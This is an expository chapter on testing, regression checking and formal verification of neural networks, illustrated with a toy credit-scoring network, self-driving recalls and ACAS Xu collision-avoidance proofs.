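A checklist of test categories has two weaknesses. It covers a hazard, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk, only if somebody thought to list it. And passing one test doesn't show that the network handles the whole category correctly. Suppose the lender's checklist included "debt between half and one and a half times yearly income, three or more missed payments". The example network refuses B, who belongs to this category, but approves someone with the same record and a debt of 0.9 times yearly income. Developers can use narrower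 categories, but then they need many more tests.

### How much a run without failures proves

Random testing offers a different kind of evidence, an upper limit on how often the system fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, engineers look for the failure rate at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

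```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3
p is about 3/n when p is small
```

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower it to one in a million, engineers need three million tests without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they need about 300 million miles without one. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

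This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so it is attractive for a system that nobody can read. It requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of real use. Engineers choose the combinations in a covering array deliberately, so passing 40 such tests does not show that the failure rate is below 7.5%. The tests must also be independent, and repeated drives along the same road in the same weather are not. The result applies only to the set of weights that engineers tested.

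The bound is also an average over all cases. If one applicant in a thousand has small debts and many missed payments, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of including no such applicant. The network could decide every such application wrongly and still pass.

Someone must also know the right answer for each test. In written software, that answer comes from the requirements. A lender can look up whether past borrowers repaid, but it usually can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers who test image networks often assume that a slightly altered picture should get the same answer as the original, but this assumption holds only for small changes.

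### What simulation adds

Car developers can run many more tests in simulation. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that the industry commonly uses detailed simulators to reduce the cost of testing. A simulator can also put a cyclist in front of the car thousands of times without endangering anyone, and repeat the scene with only the van's distance changed. It tracks every object's position, so it can detect collisions automatically.

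Three million simulated drives without a collision put the 95% upper bound on the collision rate in that simulator at one in a million drives. To apply this figure to real roads, engineers have to assume that simulated images affect the network as real ones would, that simulated drivers and cyclists behave like real people, and that hazards come up as often as they do on the road. The first assumption is hard to take for granted because slightly darkening an image made a steering network turn towards a guardrail.

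Engineers can test these assumptions by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing how the car responds. Automatic measures of realism are less reliable. Arif and colleagues scored their altered images with a standard measure and found that images with the same score could be easy to recognise or unrecognisable. They leave it to experts in each field to decide which combinations are plausible. Even a very realistic simulator produces only the hazards that someone has built into it or that its software can generate, so a long run without collisions provides no evidence of how the car would handle other hazards.

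## Regression testing after a network is retrained

A network's test results apply only to the weights it had when it was tested. Lenders retrain credit models as borrowers and the economy change, and developers of self-driving cars keep updating their software. After each update, they need regression tests, which rerun earlier tests to check that what worked still works. With written code, engineers can often work out which tests a change could affect and skip the rest.

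### Following a change through written code

Suppose the lender's program contains four functions:

| Function | Other functions it uses |
|---|---|
| `debt_ratio` | none |
| `decide` | `debt_ratio` |
| `write_letter` | `decide` |
| `monthly_payment` | none |

Suppose a programmer changes `debt_ratio`. To find the affected tests, an engineer starts a list with that function, adds everything that uses it (`decide`), and then adds everything that uses `decide` (`write_letter`). Nothing uses `write_letter`, so the list is complete. The engineer reruns every test that covers a function on the list and skips the tests that cover only `monthly_payment`. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) describes this procedure for the programming language Ada.

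Running only the tests that a change could affect can save a lot of time. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes to open-source software, in which only about 8% to 17% of tests were relevant to a typical change. Identifying those tests can be difficult. In Python, for example, several functions can share a name, and a tool can't always tell which one a line of code will call. Wang and colleagues built a tool that first assumes it could be any of them, then uses the context and records of earlier test runs to rule some out. On 500 changes to ten projects, it skipped 70% of the test files, cut testing time by 46% and missed an affected test for only two changes.

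Dependency analysis also covers cases that nobody tested. If a change can't reach `monthly_payment`, that function will give the same answer as before for every possible loan.

### Why retraining leaves nothing to select by

Retraining changes only the example network's weights. If the weights are in a separate file, as in the helicopter project, a tool that compares source code finds no change and selects no tests. If engineers configure the tool to treat the weights as part of the program, it selects every test, because every test depends on them.

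When only one weight changes, activation patterns can narrow down which cases to retest. Applicant A's h2 is zero, so changing the weight on h2 can't alter A's score. But retraining changes many weights at once. The single training step in the first section changed five of the nine, including the constant 3, which is part of every applicant's score.

Rerunning all the tests is quick for a credit network, which can score thousands of past loans in seconds. It takes longer for a car that has to drive through thousands of simulated scenes. In both cases, engineers also lose the guarantee that answers to untested inputs stay the same. A test that passes after retraining shows that the network still handles that one input, but the answer for a similar input may have changed.

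### Approving applicant B

Suppose the lender decides that it should have approved B, and an engineer raises the weight on h2 from 1 to 1.1. The lender has three old tests, which are the first three rows here:

| Debt | Missed payments | h1 | h2 | Old score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (applicant A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | still approve |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | still refuse |
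| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | −3 | −2.6 | still refuse |
| 1 | 3 (applicant B) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse, now approve |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse, now approve |

B gets the loan and all three old tests pass. Selecting tests by activation pattern would also have worked here, since only the third test has h2 above zero, but that test passes. No test covered the applicant in the last row, who now also gets a loan.

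The new scores contain a worse problem. Someone with three missed payments now scores higher than someone with the same debt and two. When both hidden units are above zero, the formula used to be 3 − 3·x1, and it is now:

```
score = 2.6 - 2.9*x1 + 0.2*x2
```

Each further missed payment therefore adds 0.2 points. The lender would refuse someone who owes two years' income and has never missed a payment, but approve someone with the same debt and 17 missed payments. A change of 0.1 to one weight was enough to stop h1 and h2 from balancing.

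The new approval in the last row isn't necessarily a mistake, because the lender's written rule would also have approved that applicant. If more missed payments may never raise the score, any network that approves B must also approve someone with B's debt and two missed payments. The three old tests don't reveal that the lender can't approve B and refuse that person while keeping the score monotonic.

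### 400 cases gained, 300 lost

Now suppose the lender retrains a larger network and tests both versions on the same 10,000 past loans. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,200 | 300 |
| Old network wrong | 400 | 100 |

The new network gets 400 cases right that the old one got wrong, and gets 300 wrong that the old one got right. Each of those 300 cases is a negative flip. The measure comes from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as negative flips as a share of all cases, which is 3% here. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right instead, which gives 3.2%.

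If the lender requires that no old test fail, it must reject this update. It would probably have to do so even with a much smaller test suite, because the new network has only about a 4% chance of getting every loan right in a random sample of 100 that the old one got right. If the lender requires only that accuracy not fall, it accepts the update and may never look at the 300.

The lender can check whether the gain in accuracy is more than luck with a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 9,300 cases on which the networks are both right or both wrong, and asks whether the other 700 are split too unevenly for chance:

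```
(gained - lost)^2 / (gained + lost) = (400 - 300)^2 / 700 = 14.3
```

If the two networks were equally accurate, McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 14.3 about once in 6,000 comparisons. The improvement is therefore almost certainly real. With a tenth as many loans and the same proportions, the statistic would be only 1.43, and the lender couldn't rule out chance. However, McNemar's test measures only the average difference, and a network that is better on average can still seriously harm a particular group.

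The lender needs to know who the 300 newly misjudged applicants are. If 200 of them were among 500 self-employed applicants, and the new network corrected no earlier errors in that group, its accuracy for self-employed people would have fallen by 40 percentage points. The type of error also matters, because some of the 300 repaid and would now be refused, while others defaulted and would now get a loan. The file also leaves out most people the lender refused in the past.

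Many of the 300 flips are probably borderline cases, which staff could review, but *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can also affect cases on which the old model was confident, for example because it relied on a misleading correlation. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that flips in language models were not limited to the old model's hardest questions. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor answered "howler monkey". They also found that no single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

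### How many decisions change

Churn is the share of cases that get a different decision after an update, whether or not the decision is correct. In the lender's table, 700 decisions changed, so churn is 7%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which here is 5% + 4% = 9%. It also can't be below 1%, because accuracy rose by one percentage point.

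They also measured churn in neural networks trained on lending data. To imitate a small update, they compared a network trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. For a large update, they trained the first network on half the data instead.

| Data | Churn after small update | Churn after large update |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| HMDA (US mortgages) | 0.7% | 4.2% |

The networks ranked applicants about equally well before and after, so the usual performance figures would not have revealed these changes.

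Some churn comes from the random starting weights rather than from new data. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, retrained small networks on four datasets, one of them FICO's data on home equity loans, and changed one thing at a time. These are the average shares of test predictions that changed:

| What changed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Training data resampled at random | 4.9% |
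| Random starting weights only | 4.6% |
| New cases added to the data | 2.2% |
| 1% to 10% of the cases removed | 1.9% |
| Small random changes to the finished weights | 0.95% |

Retraining kept the same random starting weights in every row except the second. Retraining on identical data with different starting weights changed about twice as many predictions as adding new cases did.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

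Researchers call a set of models with roughly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman described such sets in 2001. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that equally accurate models have disagreed about individuals in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that relying on any single medical model makes the outcome for some patients depend on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

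How serious disagreement between models looks depends on how researchers count it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two models for college admissions put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, although neither model was more lenient overall. Many of those applicants moved only slightly, but some moved at least three tenths of the way up or down the ranking. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies models that predict reoffending, argues that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. Even when many good models exist, their predictions may mostly overlap.

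The figures from Kostrzewa and Zięba support that more moderate view, since changing the starting weights left about 95% of predictions unchanged. Among the other 5%, a lender could reject an applicant and send an accurate notice about missed payments, even though different starting weights would have produced an approval from the same application and training data.

### Reasons and advice that change

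Retraining can also change the reasons for a refusal while the refusal stays the same. Take someone who owes two years' income and has missed five payments. The example network refuses this person both before and after the engineer changes the weight on h2. With applicant A as the baseline, the Shapley shares are:

| Weight on h2 | Score | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
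| 1.1 | −2.2 | −3.45 | +0.25 |

Missed payments count against the applicant in the first version of the network and in their favour in the second. A regression test that compares only decisions would pass, so lenders also need to compare the reasons for them.

Larger models have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that the stated reasons for a high-confidence refusal in a German credit dataset varied substantially between runs. Some of this variation comes from retraining and some from SHAP's random sampling, so a lender should first rerun the explanation on unchanged weights to measure the variation due to sampling alone. Even models that make identical decisions can make them for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites two credit models that agreed on every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on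 variables such as income and tax history.

Retraining can also make advice to applicants out of date. Suppose the lender truthfully tells B that a tenth less debt would have secured the loan. B spends six months paying off that tenth, but meanwhile retraining lowers the constant in the score from 3 to 2.6 and changes nothing else. B now scores −0.1 and is refused again, yet all three of the lender's old tests would still pass. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) discusses the argument that a lender should honour such advice even if the model changes.

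Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this kind of advice still holds after the model changes. On the home equity data, advice from a standard method that looks for the smallest sufficient change held in 52% of cases, averaged over eight kinds of model change. Two methods designed to withstand retraining raised this to 98% and 99%, but their advice required applicants to change their figures about twice as much. A third method reached 95% with smaller changes than the standard one, but its success rate fell to 59% on a medical dataset.

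Durable advice also tends to demand more from minorities. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found that it tends to steer people towards profiles common among successful past cases, which usually means the majority group. They propose that the lender share the burden by training several models of similar accuracy and deploying the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If each model has an even chance of keeping B's advice valid, the chance that at least one of ten independently drawn models does so is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

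The lender can deploy only one model, though, and the one that keeps B's advice valid may invalidate another applicant's. In experiments on 36 datasets, picking the best of 10 models increased the share of advice that stayed valid, and picking the best of 100 increased it further. The gains were largest where about half of the advice would have stayed valid anyway. Often no model kept all the advice valid. But the method takes fairly little extra work, since developers usually train several models before choosing one.

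### Keeping flips down

Developers can discourage negative flips by training the new network on the loan records as usual while also penalizing it for departing from the old network's output. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version that starts with a limit on the negative flip rate, which can be zero, and then relaxes it into a similar penalty. Meeting the limit on the training data doesn't guarantee the same rate for new applicants. The penalty can also preserve the old network's mistakes, unless developers apply it only where the old network was right.

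Another option is to blend the old and new weights, a method *RAGFlip* (2026) traces to a 2024 study. This wouldn't help with the edit for B, because with any weight on h2 between 1 and 1.1, the network still approves both B and the applicant with two missed payments, and still gives B the higher score.

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, which reduces the effect of chance in any one training run. If the scores for an applicant vary independently from run to run, averaging ten of them cuts the typical variation by about two thirds. The lender then has to run ten networks for each application and explain a decision that depends on all of them. The lender could also keep the old network for cases where the new one seems likely to make a mistake. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models as a proof of concept, but the approach requires a reliable way to recognise those cases.

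Training extra networks can help find the decisions likely to flip after retraining. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several networks on the old data with different random seeds and noted the cases where they disagreed. For the credit data, these cases included 85% of the decisions that changed after a small update, but only 47% of those that changed after a large one. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that even one extra model, trained on resampled data, predicted flips better than the original model's uncertainty did on every chemistry dataset tested.

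Keeping the same random seed takes no extra work and removes one source of churn. But the seed is an arbitrary choice, and resampling the data changed 4.9% of predictions in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests even with the starting weights fixed. Developers should vary the seed when judging whether a new design is better. Tan's main standard for comparing credit models requires a difference to be statistically clear for every seed on a list Tan fixed in advance.

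Lenders can also keep a set of protected cases that no update may get wrong. Each should have a clear right answer, since a long list of ordinary loans would block nearly every update. Developers could get around this test by retraining until a network passes by chance. With the earlier example's 4% chance of passing 100 cases, they would need about 25 attempts on average, and the successful network might still make new errors on around 3% of all other cases.

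Metamorphic tests compare a network's answers to related inputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer. For example, a tester can add one missed payment to each application and check that the score doesn't rise. The original example network passes this test, but the edited one fails when the tester compares two missed payments with three at B's level of debt. These tests take little effort to run and remain useful after every retraining, but they check only the pairs that someone runs, whereas a formal proof can cover every applicant.

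### School buses and staged release

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

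Waymo didn't explain in the filing what the new predictions were meant to improve, or whether they came from a trained network, as such predictions usually do. The case still shows how a change to one component can cause harm through another that nobody had changed. Dependency analysis could have identified the older feature as affected, because that feature used the predictions. But rerunning the feature's tests would have exposed the fault only if one of them included a stopped school bus that triggered the wrong prediction.

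Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and later traced the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. In November, the company gradually installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

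On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

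Releasing an update to a small group first can limit the damage from faults that testing misses. In October 2021, Tesla sent new software to drivers in a limited early-access programme. The software disrupted communication between two chips, so the car's vision networks ran less consistently and sometimes triggered emergency braking for no reason. Tesla began receiving reports the next morning. Within hours it cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it, and on the others it switched off the braking feature or restored earlier software. It began releasing a corrected version the following day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Nobody had retrained the networks, but the same precaution works for new weights.

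Drivers noticed Tesla's fault quickly because false braking is hard to miss. A rarer fault can easily get through a small first stage.

A lender may wait months or years to learn whether a retrained network judges applicants well, because borrowers can take that long to default. In the meantime, it can run the new network alongside the old one on live applications, with the old one still making the decisions. Staff can then see every decision and reason that changed before the new network affects any applicant, although they can't yet tell which network is right.

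## Proving stated properties of a network

A lender can run pairs of applications through a retrained network and discover that an extra missed payment raises someone's score, but it needs a proof to establish that this never happens. The lender first states the requirement as a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output. It then has to show that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. The proof doesn't require anyone to know what a particular weight is for.

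### Checking every possible applicant

Suppose the lender wants the example network to have this property:

- Inputs: debt and missed payments are both zero or more.
- Output: increasing either one while the other stays the same never raises the score.

Tests can't prove the property, because there are infinitely many possible debt amounts. But two hidden units allow at most four activation patterns, and the score follows a linear formula within each.

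One of the four patterns, with h2 above zero and h1 at zero, is impossible. If h1 is zero, then 2·x1 + x2 is at most 2, so x2 is at most 2 − 2·x1. The sum inside h2 is therefore at most:

```
x1 + 2*(2 - 2*x1) - 4 = -3*x1
```

Debt is never negative here, so this sum is never above zero, and neither is h2. That leaves three patterns:

| Units above zero | Score | Change per extra year's income owed | Change per extra missed payment |
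|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 only | 7 − 4·x1 − 2·x2 | −4 | −2 |
| h1 and h2 | 3 − 3·x1 | −3 | 0 |

None of the changes is positive. The score also doesn't jump between patterns, because each hidden unit rises gradually from zero. More debt or more missed payments can therefore never raise any applicant's score, which proves the property. The network has this property even though h2 breaks NeuroDecision's path rule, because the rule is sufficient for a monotonic score but not necessary.

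The proof holds only for the stated range of inputs. If a data error gave someone a debt of −1, h2 could be above zero when h1 is not, and a third missed payment would raise that person's score from 3 to 4. The lender can prevent this with a line of ordinary code that rejects negative debts.

### When a property fails

The proof fails for the version of the network in which an engineer raised the weight on h2 to 1.1, because each extra missed payment then adds 0.2 points when both units are above zero. As a counterexample, an applicant who owes one year's income and has missed three payments scores higher than one who owes the same and has missed two.

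If the weight on h2 is w, each extra missed payment changes the score by −2 + 2·w when both units are above zero. Any weight above 1 breaks the property, and the original weight was already 1.

The lender can also turn its written rule into the property that anyone with three or more missed payments must score 0 or less. For these applicants, the sum inside h1 is at least 1 and the sum inside h2 is at least 2, whatever their debt. Both units are therefore above zero, and the score is 3 − 3·x1. This is positive for debts below one year's income, so the property fails, and someone with half a year's debt and three missed payments is a counterexample. Attempting the proof reveals this exception, which full neuron coverage did not, but only if someone thinks to state the property.

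### How solvers handle larger networks

Engineers check larger networks with programs called solvers. A solver searches for an input that violates the property, and it proves the property if it shows that none exists. The simplest method is to check every activation pattern, but each extra hidden unit can double the number of patterns. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10^90.

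Solvers therefore calculate bounds to avoid splitting into cases where they can. Suppose the lender wants to prove that the network refuses anyone who owes two to three times their yearly income and has missed at most ten payments:

```
sum inside h1:  from 2*2 + 0 - 2 = 2    to  2*3 + 10 - 2 = 14
sum inside h2:  from 2 + 2*0 - 4 = -2   to  3 + 2*10 - 4 = 19
score:          at most 3 - 2*2 + 19 = 18
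```

The first line shows that h1 is always above zero, so the solver doesn't need to consider the alternative. But a maximum score of 18 doesn't prove that everyone in this group is refused. It combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, and no applicant has both. The solver therefore splits on h2:

- If h2 is zero, the score is 7 − 4·x1 − 2·x2, which is at most −1.
- If h2 is above zero, the score is 3 − 3·x1, which is at most −3.

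The network refuses everyone in both cases, which proves the property. In a larger network, the solver recalculates the bounds after each split, and the tighter bounds often determine the states of other units too.

Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an influential early solver, combines these steps with the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a hidden unit's output to disagree with the sum inside it, then repairs the mismatch. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to settle all the rest.

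This doesn't always work. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to build any puzzle of a type called 3-SAT as a network. Such a puzzle asks whether a list of conditions like "at least one of a, b and c is true" can all hold together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single hidden unit can check one condition:

```
1 - max(0, 1 - (a + b + c))
```

The result is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The lack of a known method doesn't prove that every method must take exponential time, but splitting into cases can take that long.

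### Proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. ACAS Xu gives one of five instructions: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had calculated a table of scores for these instructions. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that even a thinned-out version of the table covered 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

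Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. Katz and colleagues checked a version with 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

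The imitation is imperfect. Where the table called for a turn, one network that Julian and colleagues trained gave the same instruction 90% to 94% of the time, although it did better than the table on most measures in simulated flights. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that can't rule out a dangerous instruction somewhere in between. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

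| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| Other aircraft straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
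| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

They proved the remaining three properties on one network each. One of those proofs took 50 hours.

The two refuted properties led to different decisions. The researchers judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous instruction. The other counterexample showed a disagreement with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. A counterexample shows that a network and a property conflict, but someone still has to decide which one to change.

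### Several aircraft at once

These networks consider only one other aircraft at a time. When there are several, ACAS Xu scores the instructions for each aircraft separately and then combines the scores. Julian and colleagues describe two ways to do this: add up the scores, or consider only the worst case. Here is an invented example with three instructions, where lower scores are better:

| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
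|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1, straight ahead | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Aircraft 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Worst case | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The worst-case rule gives a left turn, but the sum gives "clear of conflict". A proof that the network never gives that instruction with an aircraft straight ahead would still hold for aircraft 1 alone, but not for the combined system. Staying on course might even be right if both turns led towards aircraft 2. To prove something about the combined system, engineers would have to state a property that covers both aircraft and check two copies of the network together with the rule that combines them.

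The rule for combining scores is written code, so engineers can trace it to a requirement and argue about it. In an end-to-end driving model, the network itself combines information about the hazards, and there may be no separate scores to inspect.

### What current solvers manage

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 solvers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, solving 94% of the problems. It solved every problem from the original ACAS Xu set within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

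These are the winner's results on some of the sets, including three from a second track:

| Subject | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original ten properties | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| ACAS Xu, monotonicity (second track) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control (second track) | 50 | 34 | 16 |
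| Object detection in small images | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Aircraft instructions from two networks compared (second track) | 50 | 46 | 4 |

Solvers may not reach 94% on other networks, because participants vote on which problem sets enter the main track, and some sets are much harder than others. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers. Of those 60, 36 were chosen because a solver had needed more than 100 seconds or run out of time.

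None of the sets concerns credit, although the developers of one solver, NNV, have also built a version for certifying fairness. The sets on aircraft parts and on database and streaming software come closest because they include monotonicity requirements. The aircraft-part networks have 400 to 800 inputs, about as many as a large credit model, so a lender could plausibly use the same solvers. But the monotonicity problems for these networks cover only changes of 5% to 20% from a given set of readings, and a lender would want a proof that covers all applicants.

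Solvers also make mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed solver gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope that solvers will eventually have to produce proofs that others can check.

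Rounding also complicates verification. On adaptive cruise control, the winner refuted 16 properties and proved the other 34, but two other solvers refuted 17, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. The competition's rules allow this when a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001. An applicant like B, whose score is exactly at the threshold, would present the same difficulty.

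### "Income" is an input, "a cyclist" is not

Engineers have to state a property in terms of the numbers the network receives. A credit model may receive income as one of those numbers, so a lender can write "income above $50,000" directly. A camera network receives millions of brightness values, and nobody knows how to write "there is a cyclist ahead" as a condition on them, which would amount to writing a cyclist detector.

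Properties for image networks therefore usually require the network to give the same answer when the pixels of one picture change slightly. In 36 of 45 traffic-sign problems, the winning solver found a slight change that altered the answer, and it proved none of the other nine. Even a successful proof covers only near-copies of the original picture. It would not apply if the cyclist were a metre further to the left, because many pixels would change completely.

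Researchers can get around this by placing a second network before the one under test to generate images from a few named quantities. In one competition set, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and four more numbers control the surroundings. Each property requires the network under test to estimate a distance close to the requested one. The winner proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. In another set, the generator draws a taxiway from an aircraft's position and heading, and the winner proved 59 of 60 properties of the steering network. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated range, but they don't establish that real scenes look like those images.

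Engineers can also prove properties of a later stage that receives named quantities, as the ACAS Xu networks do, but such a proof assumes those quantities are correct. In the Tempe crash, proving that the planner always brakes for pedestrians would not have helped, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

Some credit requirements can't be proved either, even though the inputs are named. "Approve applicants who are likely to repay" depends on what borrowers later do, which is neither an input nor an output of the network. To check it, the lender still needs past loans that resemble future ones. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) argues that a specification for learned software must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

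## Records and assurance processes that replace the trace

A lender can't prove that its network approves the people who will repay, so it has to rely on evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, and on records of what the model does in use. Aviation regulators have described this kind of evidence in the most detail. The simplest substitutes for a trace start with the training examples.

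### Dividing the domain into parts

Aravantinos and Diehl want developers to justify each training example, much as a programmer justifies each line of code. A link to one broad requirement can't justify each example, so developers write a domain coverage model. For a network that must recognise obstacles in urban areas, the model divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Developers link each picture to a part, and each part to the requirement. Doing this can reveal misunderstandings, such as whether a motorway within the city limits counts as urban.

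A lender could sort its past loans in the same way. Here is an invented file of 20,000:

| | 0 to 2 missed payments | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below one year's income | 12,400 | 35 |
| Debt of one year's income or more | 7,100 | 465 |

The example network approves people with small debts and bad payment records, and a reviewer looking at h2 couldn't tell whether this exception reflects a real pattern in repayment or an accident of training. The file contains only 35 loans to such people. If 30 of them repaid, the group's true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, so there isn't enough data to determine whether the exception is justified.

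Developers must also decide how finely to divide the domain. A part is too broad to justify any of its examples if too many fall into it, and too narrow to fill if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl do not specify the numbers, and they let developers adjust the parts after seeing the data. A careless lender could therefore merge the two cells in the first row. The merged cell would contain 12,435 loans for debts below one year's income, with no sign of a gap.

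The reviewer was right to object that such links give no confidence in the trained network, since the table's counts describe only the loan file and not what the network did. The lender could collect 2,000 more loans for the thin cell, retrain, and have excellent coverage even if the new network still misjudged those borrowers. The division is more useful if the lender also reports test results for each cell, because a reviewer can then see where the network does badly as well as where data are scarce.

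### Justifying each version by the one before

Since nobody can explain the weights, Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Engineers mostly find a good network by trial and error, so the justification for each version is that it did better than the last. The engineers choose one measure of quality, keep every version, and link each new version to its predecessor and to the results of both. The measure can treat errors differently, for example by tolerating a car mistaken for a pedestrian but not the reverse. If the engineers change the measure midway, they have to recheck the whole chain of versions.

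The reviewer who criticised the links to training data called this idea an "excellent combination of design and testing traceability". But Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can cheat by delivering only the final version and claiming to have found it at the first attempt. An assessor could insist that every chain start from an approved simple network, but the developer could then link the last version directly to the first. The assessor could also limit each step, say to one added layer, but this might block good designs because some networks improve only after several layers are added. Suppliers may also object to handing over a history that reveals their production secrets.

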